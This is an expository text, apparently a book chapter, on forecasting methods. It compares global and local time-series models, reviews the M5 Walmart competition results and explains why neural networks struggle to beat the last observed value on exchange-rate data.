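Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that a global model is in principle no more restrictive than a separate model for each series, even though it uses the same function for all of them.

A local method takes a history X, fits a model to it and returns a forecast. Because the same history always leads to the same forecast, the whole procedure, including the fitting, is one function g from histories to forecasts, and F = g(X) for every series. A global model flexible enough to represent g can therefore give exactly the same forecasts as the separate local models, even if the series have nothing in common.

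A global model is guaranteed to match the forecasts of separate local models only if it receives each series' whole history. Suppose two series have identical values over the last 12 months but different ones before that. Two ARIMA models may forecast them differently, while a global model with 12 months of input has to give both the same forecast. Global models therefore need longer inputs than local ones. The proof that a global model can match local ones shows only that a suitable function exists, and training may not find it.

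The second result of Montero-Manso and Hyndman concerns overfitting. Scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1, and let |H| be the number of different functions a method can choose from. For a single function fixed in advance, the probability that its average error on n independent observations differs from its true expected error by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²). A method that searches through |H| functions has |H| chances of a misleadingly good fit, so the probability is at most |H| times as large. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives

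E_out < E_in + √[(log|H| + log(2/δ)) / (2n)]

Here E_in is the average error on the training data and E_out the expected error on new data. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With K independent series of N observations each, n is NK. A local method chooses one function per series, from sets H₁ to H_K, and a global method chooses one function from a set J:

local: E_out < E_in + √[(log|H₁| + … + log|H_K| + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

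global: E_out < E_in + √[(log|J| + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)]

The possible gap between training error and true error grows with the number of functions a method can choose from and shrinks with the amount of data. A local method fits a separate model to each series, so adding a series brings more data but also another model to fit, and the possible gap stays about the same. A global method fits one model to all the series, so the added data shrinks the possible gap.

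Montero-Manso and Hyndman count about 2^64 possible values for each coefficient stored on a computer, so each coefficient adds about 44 to log|H|. If N is 100 and δ is 5%, local models with two coefficients each have a gap of about 0.67 regardless of the number of series, while a global model with 100 coefficients has a gap of 4.7 with one series, 0.67 with 50 and 0.15 with 1,000. A gap of 4.7 guarantees nothing, because no error can exceed 1.

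By this count, a global model can have as many coefficients as all the local models together without being more complex. The LSTM with 6,720 weights is as complex as 3,360 local models with two coefficients each. But the count doesn't fully explain accuracy, because the generic N-BEATS network has about 500 weights for each monthly M4 series and still forecasts better than ARIMA. The bound covers the worst case, in which a method could end up with any combination of weights, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman call it loose.

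The bound also concerns the average error over all series. For a single series, a local method that chooses from the same functions has the better bound, because it doesn't have to fit the other series too. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that pooling will help an economist who only wants to forecast inflation.

### Pooling on real data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested these ideas with deliberately simple global models, mainly a linear regression on past values fitted to all series at once. On the 617 monthly series of M1, a regression with 25 lags was more accurate than ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta. It had 25 coefficients, while the automatic ARIMA models had about 1,600 in total.

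The regression's error fell by almost 30% when the number of lags rose from 12 to 13, probably because a model with 13 lags can add the change in the same month of the previous year to the latest value. The model thus learned the yearly pattern without any input identifying the data as monthly. A local regression on 40 lags, fitted to each series separately, would need at least 80 observations per series, and realistically several hundred.

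Local models fitted the training data of M1, M3, M4 and a tourism dataset more closely than global models, but their errors rose more on new data, as the theory predicts. This suggests that local models forecast less accurately because they overfit, not because they are too simple to describe the series.

One weakness of these tests is that they show the test error for every possible number of lags, whereas a forecaster would have to choose the number beforehand and might not choose the best. But the pooled regression beat the local methods on nearly all of about 17 collections, so luck in choosing the lags is unlikely to explain the overall result.

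FRED-MD, the collection of most interest to economists, was one of two exceptions. It contains 107 monthly US indicators, which the researchers had already converted to growth rates or similar changes. The pooled regression beat only two of the three local methods on this collection. Its accuracy varied erratically with the number of lags and was best at around 400, which is more than 30 years of data. The other exception was a set of 72 banking and artificial series.

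### When pooling fails

Pooling reduces variance, but it adds bias if the series behave differently. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, measured both effects on data simulated from known processes. The simplest process was an autoregression with three lags. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting and forecast three periods ahead. The table gives the average sMAPE for datasets of 100 series. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

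| Method | Same process, 18 observations | Same process, 180 observations | Different processes, 180 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression, 3 lags | 17.71 | 21.07 | 21.72 |
| Pooled recurrent network, 3 lags | 18.12 | 21.37 | 21.78 |
| Pooled recurrent network, 10 lags | – | 21.22 | 20.88 |
| Local autoregression, 3 lags | 19.53 | 21.22 | 19.95 |
| Local autoregression, 10 lags | 32.92 | 21.63 | 20.34 |

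With 18 observations per series, the local model had 10% more error than the pooled regression, even though it had exactly the right form. With 180 observations, their errors were almost equal. When each series had its own coefficients, the local model was more accurate. The pooled network with ten lags came closer to the local model's accuracy than the pooled regression did, probably because the longer input contained more information about how each series behaves.

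When Hewamalage and colleagues used only a few series of 18 observations each, a local autoregression with two lags was the most accurate method. A pooled regression overtook it as they added series.

The series in an economic dataset may also provide less information than the same number of independent series, because recessions and oil shocks affect most indicators at once. By a standard formula, K series whose errors have an average correlation of r provide about as much information on the average error as K / (1 + (K − 1)r) independent series. For 107 indicators with an average correlation of 0.2, that is about five.

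The longer the series, the more similar they must be for pooling to help. Suppose half the series follow an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.3 and half with 0.7, and a pooled model uses 0.5 for all. The wrong coefficient adds about 6% of the noise variance to the squared error. Estimating a separate coefficient for each series adds about 1/T of the noise variance, where T is the number of observations per series, so local models are better once T exceeds about 16. If the coefficients are 0.45 and 0.55, pooling is better up to about 300 observations.

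Giving a global model more information about each series can reduce the problem. Montero-Manso and Hyndman trained global models on all 100,000 M4 series at once, from hourly to yearly, with 12 past values as input. For one-step-ahead forecasts, automatic ARIMA had a MASE of 0.762, compared with 0.928 for a pooled regression and 0.815 for a pooled network. Training a separate network for each frequency lowered the network's MASE to 0.763. A single network that also received each series' frequency and summary features had a MASE of 0.760, slightly better than ARIMA.

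Pooling also keeps its advantage at greater series lengths when the pattern is complex, because a model fitted to a single series needs more data to estimate it. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated series that switch between autoregressions whenever a past value crosses a threshold. With 100 series of 240 observations, the correct switching model, fitted to each series separately, had 8% more error than a recurrent network trained on all 100 together. Fitted to one series of 6,000 observations, the switching model beat every other method.

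**Series with breaks.** A break is a lasting change in how a series behaves, such as a shift to a lower inflation rate. Sprangers and colleagues simulated 300 monthly series of 144 observations and made copies that differed only by a sudden shift in level of three standard deviations. They forecast the last 18 months of both versions. N-HiTS, which used the previous 18 months as input, was almost unaffected by a shift before those months but much less accurate after a shift within them. AutoETS handled a shift six months before the forecast far better than N-HiTS did.

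A longer input helps a global model tell different series apart, but an old break also stays in that input for longer. A network trained on pooled series can learn how they behave after a break only if the training data contain many breaks at different times. If a pandemic hits all 107 indicators in the same month, that is a single event, so it gives the network little information about breaks in general.

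### Borrowing data from elsewhere

A forecaster with too few suitable series can first train the network on other data, and simulated series are the easiest to obtain. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), networks trained on simulated series forecast more accurately than models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard way of estimating a model's coefficients, once the training set was large enough. The networks needed fewer simulated examples for shorter series, and more for a process with three parameters than for a process with one. A short history therefore need not prevent a network from forecasting well if it has learned from the right kind of process, but nobody knows the true process behind an economic series.

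Sprangers and colleagues trained N-HiTS on about 1,000 simulated series of many kinds and compared it with the same network trained on 300 real M4 series. With the shortest quarterly, monthly and daily histories, the network trained on simulated data had 26% to 34% less error. With full histories, it had 7% to 17% more error at every frequency except hourly, where it did much worse. The two were equally accurate when the histories were 84 quarters, 172 months, 220 weeks and 317 days long. Converting these lengths into seasonal cycles or multiples of the forecast horizon did not produce a common threshold, so there is no single minimum length to recommend.

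With the shortest quarterly, monthly and daily histories, 300 extra training steps on the real sample raised the forecast error by 26% to 45%. AutoETS was still more accurate than all these versions of the model on quarterly and monthly data.

Tan Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, tested how much data simple methods need to match large networks pretrained on many datasets. They fitted exponential smoothing, ARIMA and gradient-boosted trees to between 2% and 100% of the training data in 30 datasets, and included a seasonal naive forecast. The pretrained networks beat the simple methods at every sample size on 16 datasets. On eight others, the simple methods needed at least 20% of the training data to catch up.

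On the remaining six, the simple methods won with 5% of the data or less. The six included daily exchange rates and FRED-MD, where 21 months were enough. The FRED-MD result needs careful interpretation, because the series appears to be an average of up to 50 standardised indicators. The simple methods also needed only the 21 months to estimate their coefficients, but used the full history when forecasting. We would expect a win with so little data if the best forecast is close to the last value, since a model needs hardly any data to learn that.

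### A test for a particular series

Published thresholds vary so much that a forecaster does better to measure the learning curve on the data at hand:

1. Reserve a fixed test period, such as the last 60 months, and use it for every sample size.
2. Train the network on the most recent 60 months before the test period, then on 90, 120, 180 and 240. Choose its settings within each sample, and average several random starting points.
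3. Fit the baselines to the same samples. Use the last value for exchange rates and price levels, the historical mean for growth rates, and an AR(1) or exponential smoothing for both.
4. For each horizon, plot the error ratio against the number of training months.

A curve that falls below 1 and stays there is evidence that the network has enough data. A curve that rises as older data are added suggests a break in the series. A curve that falls towards 1 from above is harder to interpret, because the flexible model in the first table produced the same kind of curve on a series with no pattern.

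The forecaster can compare the real curve with one from simulated random walks by generating a few hundred walks with the same length and volatility as the real series, running the same code on them and plotting their average curve alongside the real one. For growth rates, the simulated series should be random noise around a constant mean. If the two curves coincide, the network has found no more in the real series than it would in random data. If the real curve is clearly lower but still above 1, the series contains a pattern and more data could help. The forecaster can then repeat the test with 10, 50 and 100 related series in the training set to see whether the added data helps.

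## The M5 competition of 2020

The M5 data suited global models far better than economic data usually do. Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, all recorded over the same dates. Makridakis's group ran the competition from 3 March to 30 June 2020 on Kaggle, an online platform for data-science contests. It had one track for point forecasts and another for forecast distributions. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams from 101 countries entered the point-forecast track, which paid $50,000 in prizes.

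### Design and scoring

The M5 data contain 30,490 series, one for each product in each store. The organisers also added these up by product, department, category, store and state, which gives 42,840 series in total at 12 levels of aggregation. Entrants submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 product-store series, and the organisers summed them to get the rest, so the forecast for a store equalled the sum of the forecasts for its products (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*).

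The data run from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. Teams first received 1,913 days of sales and practised forecasting the next 28, with a public leaderboard showing their scores. On 1 June 2020 the organisers released the sales for those 28 days. Teams then forecast the final 28 days, from 23 May to 19 June 2016, without any feedback, and each team could enter only one set of forecasts.

Unlike M4, M5 came with explanatory variables. The organisers supplied the weekly price of each product in each store, a calendar of holidays and sporting, cultural and religious events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with SNAP, the federal food benefit. Entrants had this information for the forecast period too, since a retailer sets its own prices and knows the calendar.

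The score for one series is the root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE:

RMSSE = √{ [average of (y(t) − F(t))² over the 28 forecast days] / [average of (y(t) − y(t−1))² over the history] }

Each product's history starts with its first sale. The organisers squared the errors because many products sell nothing on most days, and absolute errors would then favour a forecast of zero. If a product sells one unit on four days out of ten, a forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 0.40, against 0.48 for a forecast of 0.4, the true average. With squared errors, the true average, which a store needs for restocking, does better, with 0.24 against 0.40.

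The overall score is a weighted sum over all series:

WRMSSE = Σ wᵢ × RMSSEᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, 42,840

The weight wᵢ is proportional to the series' sales in dollars over the last 28 days of training data. Each of the 12 levels has the same total weight, so the single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The nine upper levels contain only 154 series but have three-quarters of the total weight.

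### Results by level of aggregation

The organisers ran 24 benchmarks. The best was exponential smoothing, with components chosen automatically for each product-store series. Its forecasts for these series were added up to get the higher levels ("bottom-up"). The winner's WRMSSE was 22.4% lower. The next table shows the scores at each level, with the winner's reduction in error relative to exponential smoothing in the last column.

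| Level | Series | Last value | Same day last week | Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | Winner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 1.967 | 0.560 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| State | 3 | 1.904 | 0.673 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Store | 10 | 1.880 | 0.718 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Category | 3 | 1.947 | 0.623 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% |
| Department | 7 | 1.914 | 0.708 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
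| State and category | 9 | 1.881 | 0.760 | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% |
| State and department | 21 | 1.878 | 0.829 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% |
| Store and category | 30 | 1.798 | 0.801 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% |
| Store and department | 70 | 1.764 | 0.888 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.479 | 1.223 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 1.360 | 1.205 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 1.253 | 1.176 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
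| All levels | 42,840 | 1.752 | 0.847 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

The other leading teams also had larger gains on more aggregated sales. All of the top 50 beat exponential smoothing by more than 14% overall. Their average gain was 40% on total sales, about 23% at middle levels such as departments, and 3% at the three lowest levels.

Random variation explains most of the difference between levels. Suppose 100 products each sell one unit a day on average, varying independently with a standard deviation of one. Their total averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the noise falls from 100% of average sales to 10%. A weekend peak that all the products share stays the same size relative to average sales. Total sales therefore mostly follow a pattern, while a single product's sales in one store are mostly noise.

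Entrants had up to 59 million observations in the product-store series to learn from, so a shortage of data cannot explain the small gains at the lowest level. The best score at that level among the top 50 teams, 0.875, was only 4% below exponential smoothing's.

### The five best methods

Four of the five best entries relied on LightGBM, a fast program for fitting gradient-boosted trees. A recurrent network reads a series in order, but the trees work from a table that the forecaster prepares, with one row per product, store and day, and columns for the price, the weekday, coming events, past sales and so on. Each tree splits the rows into groups according to these columns and predicts one number for each group. The next tree corrects the remaining errors.

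| Place | Entrant | Models | Total sales | Product and store | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YeonJun Im | 220 LightGBM models | 0.199 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| 2 | Matthias Anderer | 50 LightGBM models, adjusted to N-BEATS | 0.186 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| 3 | Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong | 43 recurrent networks | 0.236 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| 4 | Masanori Miyahara | 40 LightGBM models | 0.254 | 0.886 | 0.536 |
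| 5 | Alan Lahoud | 7 LightGBM models | 0.213 | 0.897 | 0.536 |

Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, trained 110 models, one for each store, each category within a store and each department within a store. He built each model in a recursive and a direct version. The forecast for a product in a store is the simple average of the forecasts from the six models that cover it. Im used a training objective that assumes a Tweedie distribution, which allows for many zeros and a few very large values. He tested his models on the last four 28-day periods of the training data. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so he kept both versions.

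Anderer built his entry around total sales. Anderer and Li (2021), in *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, describe how it works:

1. An ensemble of N-BEATS networks forecasts total sales from past sales alone.
2. LightGBM models, one per store, forecast each product from prices, events and the calendar, without any past sales. Training multiplies the penalty on forecasts that are too low by a number λ. A λ above 1 pushes all the forecasts up, and a λ below 1 pulls them down.
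3. The forecaster picks the λ for which the product forecasts, added up, come closest to the N-BEATS forecast of total sales.

Anderer arrived at λ = 0.95 and averaged five versions with values between 0.90 and 0.99. He had the best scores of the top 50 for states, categories and departments, but was among the worst of them at the three lowest levels. The method needs an accurate forecast of the total because the right correction can change from month to month. When the sales of the practice period became public, the best λ for that period was 1.16, so the product forecasts had needed raising in one month and lowering in the next.

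Jeon and Seong were the only team in the top five whose final forecasts came from neural networks alone. They used a variant of DeepAR with about 100 input variables and trained it on sampled predictions instead of actual past values, which makes training more like real forecasting. They produced their 43 networks from only 12 training runs by saving the model at different points. Their forecasts had the lowest errors of the top 50 for each product's total sales and for its sales within each state.

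Anderer had also tried DeepAR for the product-store series, but couldn't get it to do better than LightGBM. The two experiences fit the explanation in *Forecasting with trees* that tree methods were popular in M5 because they were robust and worked well with little adjustment, while the available deep-learning software needed skilled tuning.

Miyahara trained a separate direct model for each store and each of the four forecast weeks. Lahoud trained one recursive model per department, then rescaled the forecasts so that their average for each department of each store matched average sales over the previous 28 days.

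All five entries, and essentially all of the top 50, were global models. But pooling alone achieved little. Among the organisers' benchmarks, a small neural network fitted to each series separately scored 0.977, and one fitted to all the series together scored 0.961. Both did much worse than exponential smoothing and about as badly as a version of it that ignores the weekday (0.969), so they had probably not learned the weekly pattern. Bojer (2022) also points out, in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, that the same algorithm beat the statistical benchmarks by a wide margin in some entries and lost to them in others.

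### Accuracy over the 28 days

The organisers computed the average error of the top 50 teams for each forecast day. At most levels it stayed roughly constant from the first day to the 28th. It rose clearly with the horizon only at the three lowest levels. Errors were also larger at weekends, so even the best methods had missed part of the weekly pattern.

Total sales at Walmart return to the same weekly pattern after a surprise, so a forecast for next month is nearly as accurate as one for tomorrow. Most macroeconomic series in levels behave more like a random walk, for which the typical error is 5.3 times as large 28 periods ahead as one period ahead.

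### Criticisms of the results

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, thought that the organisers had paid too little attention to how well the simple benchmark did. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat bottom-up exponential smoothing. Some of the others may have lost interest after a first attempt, but Kolassa argued that even then, beating the benchmark takes more work than putting together a standard machine-learning program. The organisers found that 672 teams had submitted at least one set of forecasts that beat it, so many had a better forecast but did not choose it.

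The winner had a smaller squared error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. Anderer's entry beat it on just 6.7%, mainly because he had submitted whole numbers, which are poor forecasts for a product that sells 0.4 units a day. He still came second because the score depends heavily on a few large totals. Exponential smoothing beat all five top entries on 19.3% of the series. As with N-HiTS on the M4 data, a large average gain is weak evidence of a gain on any one series.

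Kolassa also considers Walmart an atypical retailer because it keeps its prices low and steady and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast by smoothing. Retailers that run many promotions would probably gain more from methods that use explanatory variables.

Another weakness is that the final ranking depends on a single 28-day period. Kolassa notes that the leaderboard rewards risky forecasts, since a team gains a lot from finishing in the top ten and loses little by dropping from 20th to 50th place. He doubts that luck could explain why tree methods consistently did well, but the gaps between individual teams are less certain.

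Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, repeated the comparison over a full year. They used the 28,298 product-store series with more than two years of data and forecast 13 consecutive 28-day periods, refitting the models each time. Their LightGBM ensemble closely followed Im's method but left out the recursive models, which had added little accuracy in preliminary tests. Its average RMSSE was 0.717, against 0.713 for exponential smoothing. Im's 3.4% advantage at this level therefore disappeared, although part of the difference may come from the weighting, because they weighted all products equally and M5 gave more weight to products with high sales. They did not test the higher levels, where Im's advantage was far larger.

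### The uncertainty track

*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the second track, in which teams forecast the distribution of future sales for the same 42,840 series. They submitted quantiles, such as the level that sales should stay below 97.5% of the time. The penalty for a quantile forecast Q at probability q is q × (y − Q) if sales y are higher and (1 − q) × (Q − y) if they are lower. If the 97.5% quantile is 10 units, the penalty is 1.95 for sales of 12 and 0.05 for sales of 8. The final score scales and weights these penalties much as WRMSSE does. The winning team scored 0.154 and the runner-up 0.159. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) presents a statistical model related to exponential smoothing that scored 0.162, came sixth of 909 and had the best result at the product-store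 level. Kolassa tested a simpler method, which takes the quantiles of each series' past sales on the same weekday. It was competitive with the top 50 at the product-store level, but its average over all levels was 0.428. As with the point forecasts, complex methods gained least where the data were noisiest.

### What carries over to macroeconomic series

A national inflation rate is a total, like Walmart's overall sales, and total sales are where machine learning gained most. It would be easy to conclude that it should also do well on inflation. The benchmarks show where the gain came from. For total sales, the errors fall as follows:

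| Forecast of total sales | RMSSE |
|---|---|
| Last value | 1.967 |
| Same day last week | 0.560 |
| Exponential smoothing of total sales | 0.470 |
| The same, with SNAP days and special events | 0.350 |
| Winner | 0.199 |

The weekly pattern accounts for most of the improvement. The last known day was a Sunday, so the last-value forecast projected weekend sales onto every day of the month. Using sales from the same weekday instead removed 72% of the error. Adding two variables to exponential smoothing, the number of states with SNAP purchases that day and whether there was a special event, cut its error by a quarter, but made no difference at the three lowest levels.

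Macroeconomic forecasters have much less of this kind of information. Statistical agencies publish most of the main series with the seasonal pattern removed, and classical models already handle the seasonal pattern in unadjusted monthly data well. Forecasters know a few future influences on inflation, such as an announced change in sales tax or a regulated energy price, but they would have to predict next year's oil price, wages and interest rates. Even knowing the future inputs may not help if their relationship to the target is weak or unstable, as Meese and Rogoff found for exchange rates.

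Summing series also helps forecasts less in macroeconomics. Walmart's total sales are predictable because random changes in the sales of thousands of products cancel out. The surprises that matter for national inflation or output, such as an oil shock or a recession, hit most sectors at once and remain in the total. M5's data also cover just over five years without a recession, so the competition couldn't test its winning methods in one.

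Tree methods also cannot continue a trend beyond the values in their training data, because a tree predicts the average outcome of similar past cases. This matters little when forecasting 28 days of sales, but a forecaster who used LightGBM for the level of GDP would first have to convert the series to growth rates.

Petropoulos and colleagues also provide more direct evidence on monthly data. They ran LightGBM, ARIMA and exponential smoothing on 50,045 monthly series, which matches the number in M1, M3 and M4 combined. LightGBM had a MASE of 0.921, against 0.931 for ARIMA and 0.942 for exponential smoothing. Its advantage was 1% to 2%, compared with 22% in M5. It also took about 20 times as long to run as exponential smoothing. The two percentages use different error measures and different versions of LightGBM, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. The monthly series came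 without prices, events or any link to one another.

The M5 organisers wrote that results from a dataset on one specific activity, such as daily retail sales, cannot be generalised beyond it, apart from some broad conclusions about methods. They also called for more research to check whether machine learning is as accurate outside retail. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, found only small differences between Walmart's series and those of two other grocery retailers, the Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain. This supports applying M5's lessons to other retailers, but not to a central bank's forecasts.

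Many forecasting researchers also thought the data explained the outcome. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) asked 73 experts why machine learning had won for the first time. Only 17 responded, and the most common explanation was the dataset, which appeared in 60% of the answers. Opinions were more divided when the survey asked directly whether the success was due to the specific dataset. This is weak evidence because so few experts responded, but some of those interviewed gave more specific reasons, including the daily frequency, the single industry and the way the series add up.

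The best argument for applying M5's lessons to macroeconomics is that economists can pool data too. Makridakis and colleagues attribute much of the success of global models in M5 to the series being strongly related and covering the same dates, and say that pooling makes up for short histories. Consumer prices have a similar structure. The national index is a weighted sum of categories such as food, rent and transport, and many countries publish the same categories for the same months. A forecaster could train one model on all of them, then either add up the category forecasts (the bottom-up method) or align them with a separate forecast of the total, as Anderer did.

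Forty countries with 12 price categories each would still provide only 144,000 observations over 25 years of monthly data, about one four-hundredth of M5's maximum. These observations would also contain fewer repetitions of the patterns a model has to learn. M5 contains 277 weekly cycles for each product, while 25 years of monthly inflation contain 25 yearly cycles and perhaps three or four large inflation shocks, most of them shared by all 40 countries.

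## Exchange rates: neural networks against the last observed value

In M5, machine learning gained most where sales followed a weekly pattern that all the products shared. Exchange rates have no such pattern, and traders tend to remove any others they find. If enough traders expected the euro to rise next week, they would buy it today, and it would rise today instead. This is the usual explanation for why exchange rates behave much like random walks, as Meese and Rogoff's tests suggested. Forecasters can train networks on daily rates or even rates every 30 seconds, so a network that still loses to the last observed value may be failing because there is no pattern to learn, not because it has too little data.

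### Why flexible models lose on a random walk

Suppose the exchange rate is a random walk whose shocks e have variance σ². Over the next h periods the rate changes by c = e(T+1) + … + e(T+h), which has variance hσ². Any forecast is the last value plus a predicted change d, which can depend on past data in any way: F(h) = y(T) + d. Its expected squared error is

E[(c − d)²] = E[c²] − 2E[cd] + E[d²] = hσ² + E[d²]

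The middle term is zero because the predicted change d depends only on the past, and future shocks are unrelated to the past. The last-value forecast has d = 0, so its expected squared error is hσ². Every other forecast has an expected squared error of hσ² plus the average square of d.

A typical monthly shock for a major currency is about 2.5%. If a network usually predicts a 1% rise or fall, its expected squared error is 6.25 + 1 = 7.25, which is 16% higher than the last value's 6.25. Its root mean squared error is about 8% higher.

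On a random walk, a network's predicted changes come from chance patterns in its training sample. With more data these patterns fade, so d shrinks towards zero and the error falls towards hσ², the error from repeating the last value, but never below it.

Extrapolating a trend is especially damaging to accuracy. If a model continues a false trend of b per period, then d = hb and the extra squared error is h²b², while the unavoidable squared error grows only in proportion to h. A false trend of 0.5% a month adds 4% to the squared error one month ahead and 48% twelve months ahead.

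*Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) proves that the flat forecast is also best for a wider class of series, whose expected future value is always the current one but whose volatility can change. The paper compares two extreme models. A model that multiplies the last value by one fitted coefficient has an extra error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training windows. A model that looks up the most similar past window and repeats what followed it has at least twice the squared error of the last value, however many training windows there are, because it adds old shocks to the new ones. Neural networks fall between these extremes. The usual precautions against overfitting push their forecasts towards a flat line, which is the best forecast for such a series.

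A real exchange rate may be slightly predictable, so that E[cd] is above zero. A model then beats the last value if E[cd] is more than half of E[d²]. When the changes average about zero, the condition is

correlation of d and c > ½ × (standard deviation of d / standard deviation of c)

If the correlation between predicted and actual changes is 0.1, the best predicted changes are a tenth the size of the actual ones, and they lower the squared error by only 1% compared with forecasting the last observed value. Predicted changes a fifth the size of the actual ones cancel that gain. A model therefore needs to find a real pattern and also keep its predicted changes very small.

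### The Exchange dataset

Machine-learning papers mostly test exchange-rate forecasts on one dataset, called Exchange. It has 7,588 daily values for the currencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland against the US dollar. Researchers train on the first 70% of the days, choose settings on the next 10% and test on the last 20%. They subtract each currency's average over the training period and divide by its standard deviation to put all eight on a similar scale. The forecasts cover the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 days.

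*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes the last-value forecast that is missing from the N-HiTS tests of Challu and colleagues. In the table, the mean squared errors for N-HiTS, N-BEATS and ARIMA come from Challu and colleagues, and the rest come from Zeng and colleagues. FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer and LogTrans are Transformers for long horizons. Linear, NLinear and DLinear forecast with weighted sums of past values and have no hidden layers.

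| Forecast | 96 days | 192 days | 336 days | 720 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.305 | 0.823 |
| DLinear | 0.081 | 0.157 | 0.305 | 0.643 |
| Linear | 0.082 | 0.167 | 0.328 | 0.964 |
| NLinear | 0.089 | 0.180 | 0.331 | 1.033 |
| N-HiTS | 0.092 | 0.208 | 0.301 | 0.798 |
| N-BEATS | 0.098 | 0.225 | 0.493 | 1.108 |
| FEDformer | 0.148 | 0.271 | 0.460 | 1.195 |
| Autoformer | 0.197 | 0.300 | 0.509 | 1.447 |
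| Informer | 0.847 | 1.204 | 1.672 | 2.478 |
| LogTrans | 0.968 | 1.040 | 1.659 | 1.941 |
| ARIMA | 0.296 | 1.056 | 2.298 | 20.666 |

Zeng and colleagues report that the last value's squared error is around 45% lower than the Transformers'. That figure is for the best of them, FEDformer, at 96 days, and the gap shrinks to 38%, 34% and 31% at the longer horizons. In root mean squared error, the gap is 26% at 96 days and 17% at 720. Challu and colleagues report slightly lower errors for FEDformer, probably because they used its other version. Against their figures, the gap in squared error ranges from 42% down to 24%.

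The derivation above helps to explain these gaps. If the rates were exact random walks, a model's squared error would exceed that of the last value by the average square of the model's predicted changes. For FEDformer at 96 days the difference is 0.067, so its typical predicted change was about 0.26, compared with a typical actual change of 0.28. FEDformer therefore predicted changes almost as large as the real ones but hardly related to them. Informer's predicted changes were about three times as large as the real ones. Zeng and colleagues think the Transformers projected the wrong trends because they had overfitted sudden changes in the training data.

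Classical models can fail in the same way. ARIMA's squared error at 720 days was about 25 times that of the last value, even though the last value is the forecast of a random walk, which is itself an ARIMA model. The mean absolute errors were much closer, at 0.864 for ARIMA and 0.681 for the last value, so a few very large misses must account for most of ARIMA's squared error. Extrapolating a strong trend for 720 days could produce such misses.

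Challu and colleagues describe the same split and scaling as above, and Zeng and colleagues say they followed the setup of earlier work. The two papers report identical errors for Autoformer, Informer and LogTrans at all four horizons, which suggests that they used the same protocol or took these figures from the same earlier source.

In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) recalculated the last-value forecast with the 70/10/20 split and training-period scaling. They got 0.081 at 96 days, the same as Zeng and colleagues, and 0.810 at 720 days, where Zeng and colleagues got 0.823. They also found that many forecasting programs drop the last incomplete batch of test windows, so the score depends on the batch size. This programming error may explain the small difference at 720 days. There are only about 800 test windows at that length, and a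 program that made this error with batches of 32 would skip 30 of them.

Ait Yahia and colleagues also fitted a full linear model to the Exchange data by least squares, with a penalty on large weights that they chose on the validation data. The model used the past 720 days as input. Its squared error was 0.084 for forecasts 96 days ahead, 4% higher than the error from repeating the last value, and 0.916 for forecasts 720 days ahead, 13% higher. When they allowed stronger penalties, these gave a lower validation error, but the test error at 720 days rose to 1.10. They interpret this as a sign that the currencies behaved differently in the validation and test periods.

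The same linear model did very well on data with a daily cycle. On hourly electricity use, its squared error 96 hours ahead was 59% lower than that of a forecast repeating the previous day. The model can therefore find patterns, but the Exchange data seem to lack ones it can use.

**Results at 720 days.** At the longest horizon, some models beat the last value. N-HiTS had a 3% lower squared error and a 12% lower mean absolute error, and DLinear had a 22% lower squared error. The last value's errors also suggest that the rates were not pure random walks in the test period. On a random walk, its average squared error should be 7.4 times as large over a 720-day forecast as over a 96-day forecast, but it was ten times as large. At 192 and 336 days, the growth was much closer to that of a random walk. A lasting trend in some currencies could explain the difference, and a model that happened to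 continue such a trend would have gained from it.

However, the 1,520 test days contain only two non-overlapping 720-day periods, and the eight currencies share the dollar's movements. The linear models' errors at 720 days also varied widely, from 0.643 for DLinear to 0.964 for Linear and 1.033 for NLinear. Ait Yahia and colleagues show that all three can be written as a single linear map from past to future values, so they could learn the same kinds of pattern, although their training differed. DLinear's advantage is therefore weak evidence that exchange rates are predictable two years ahead.

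### Recent studies of single currencies

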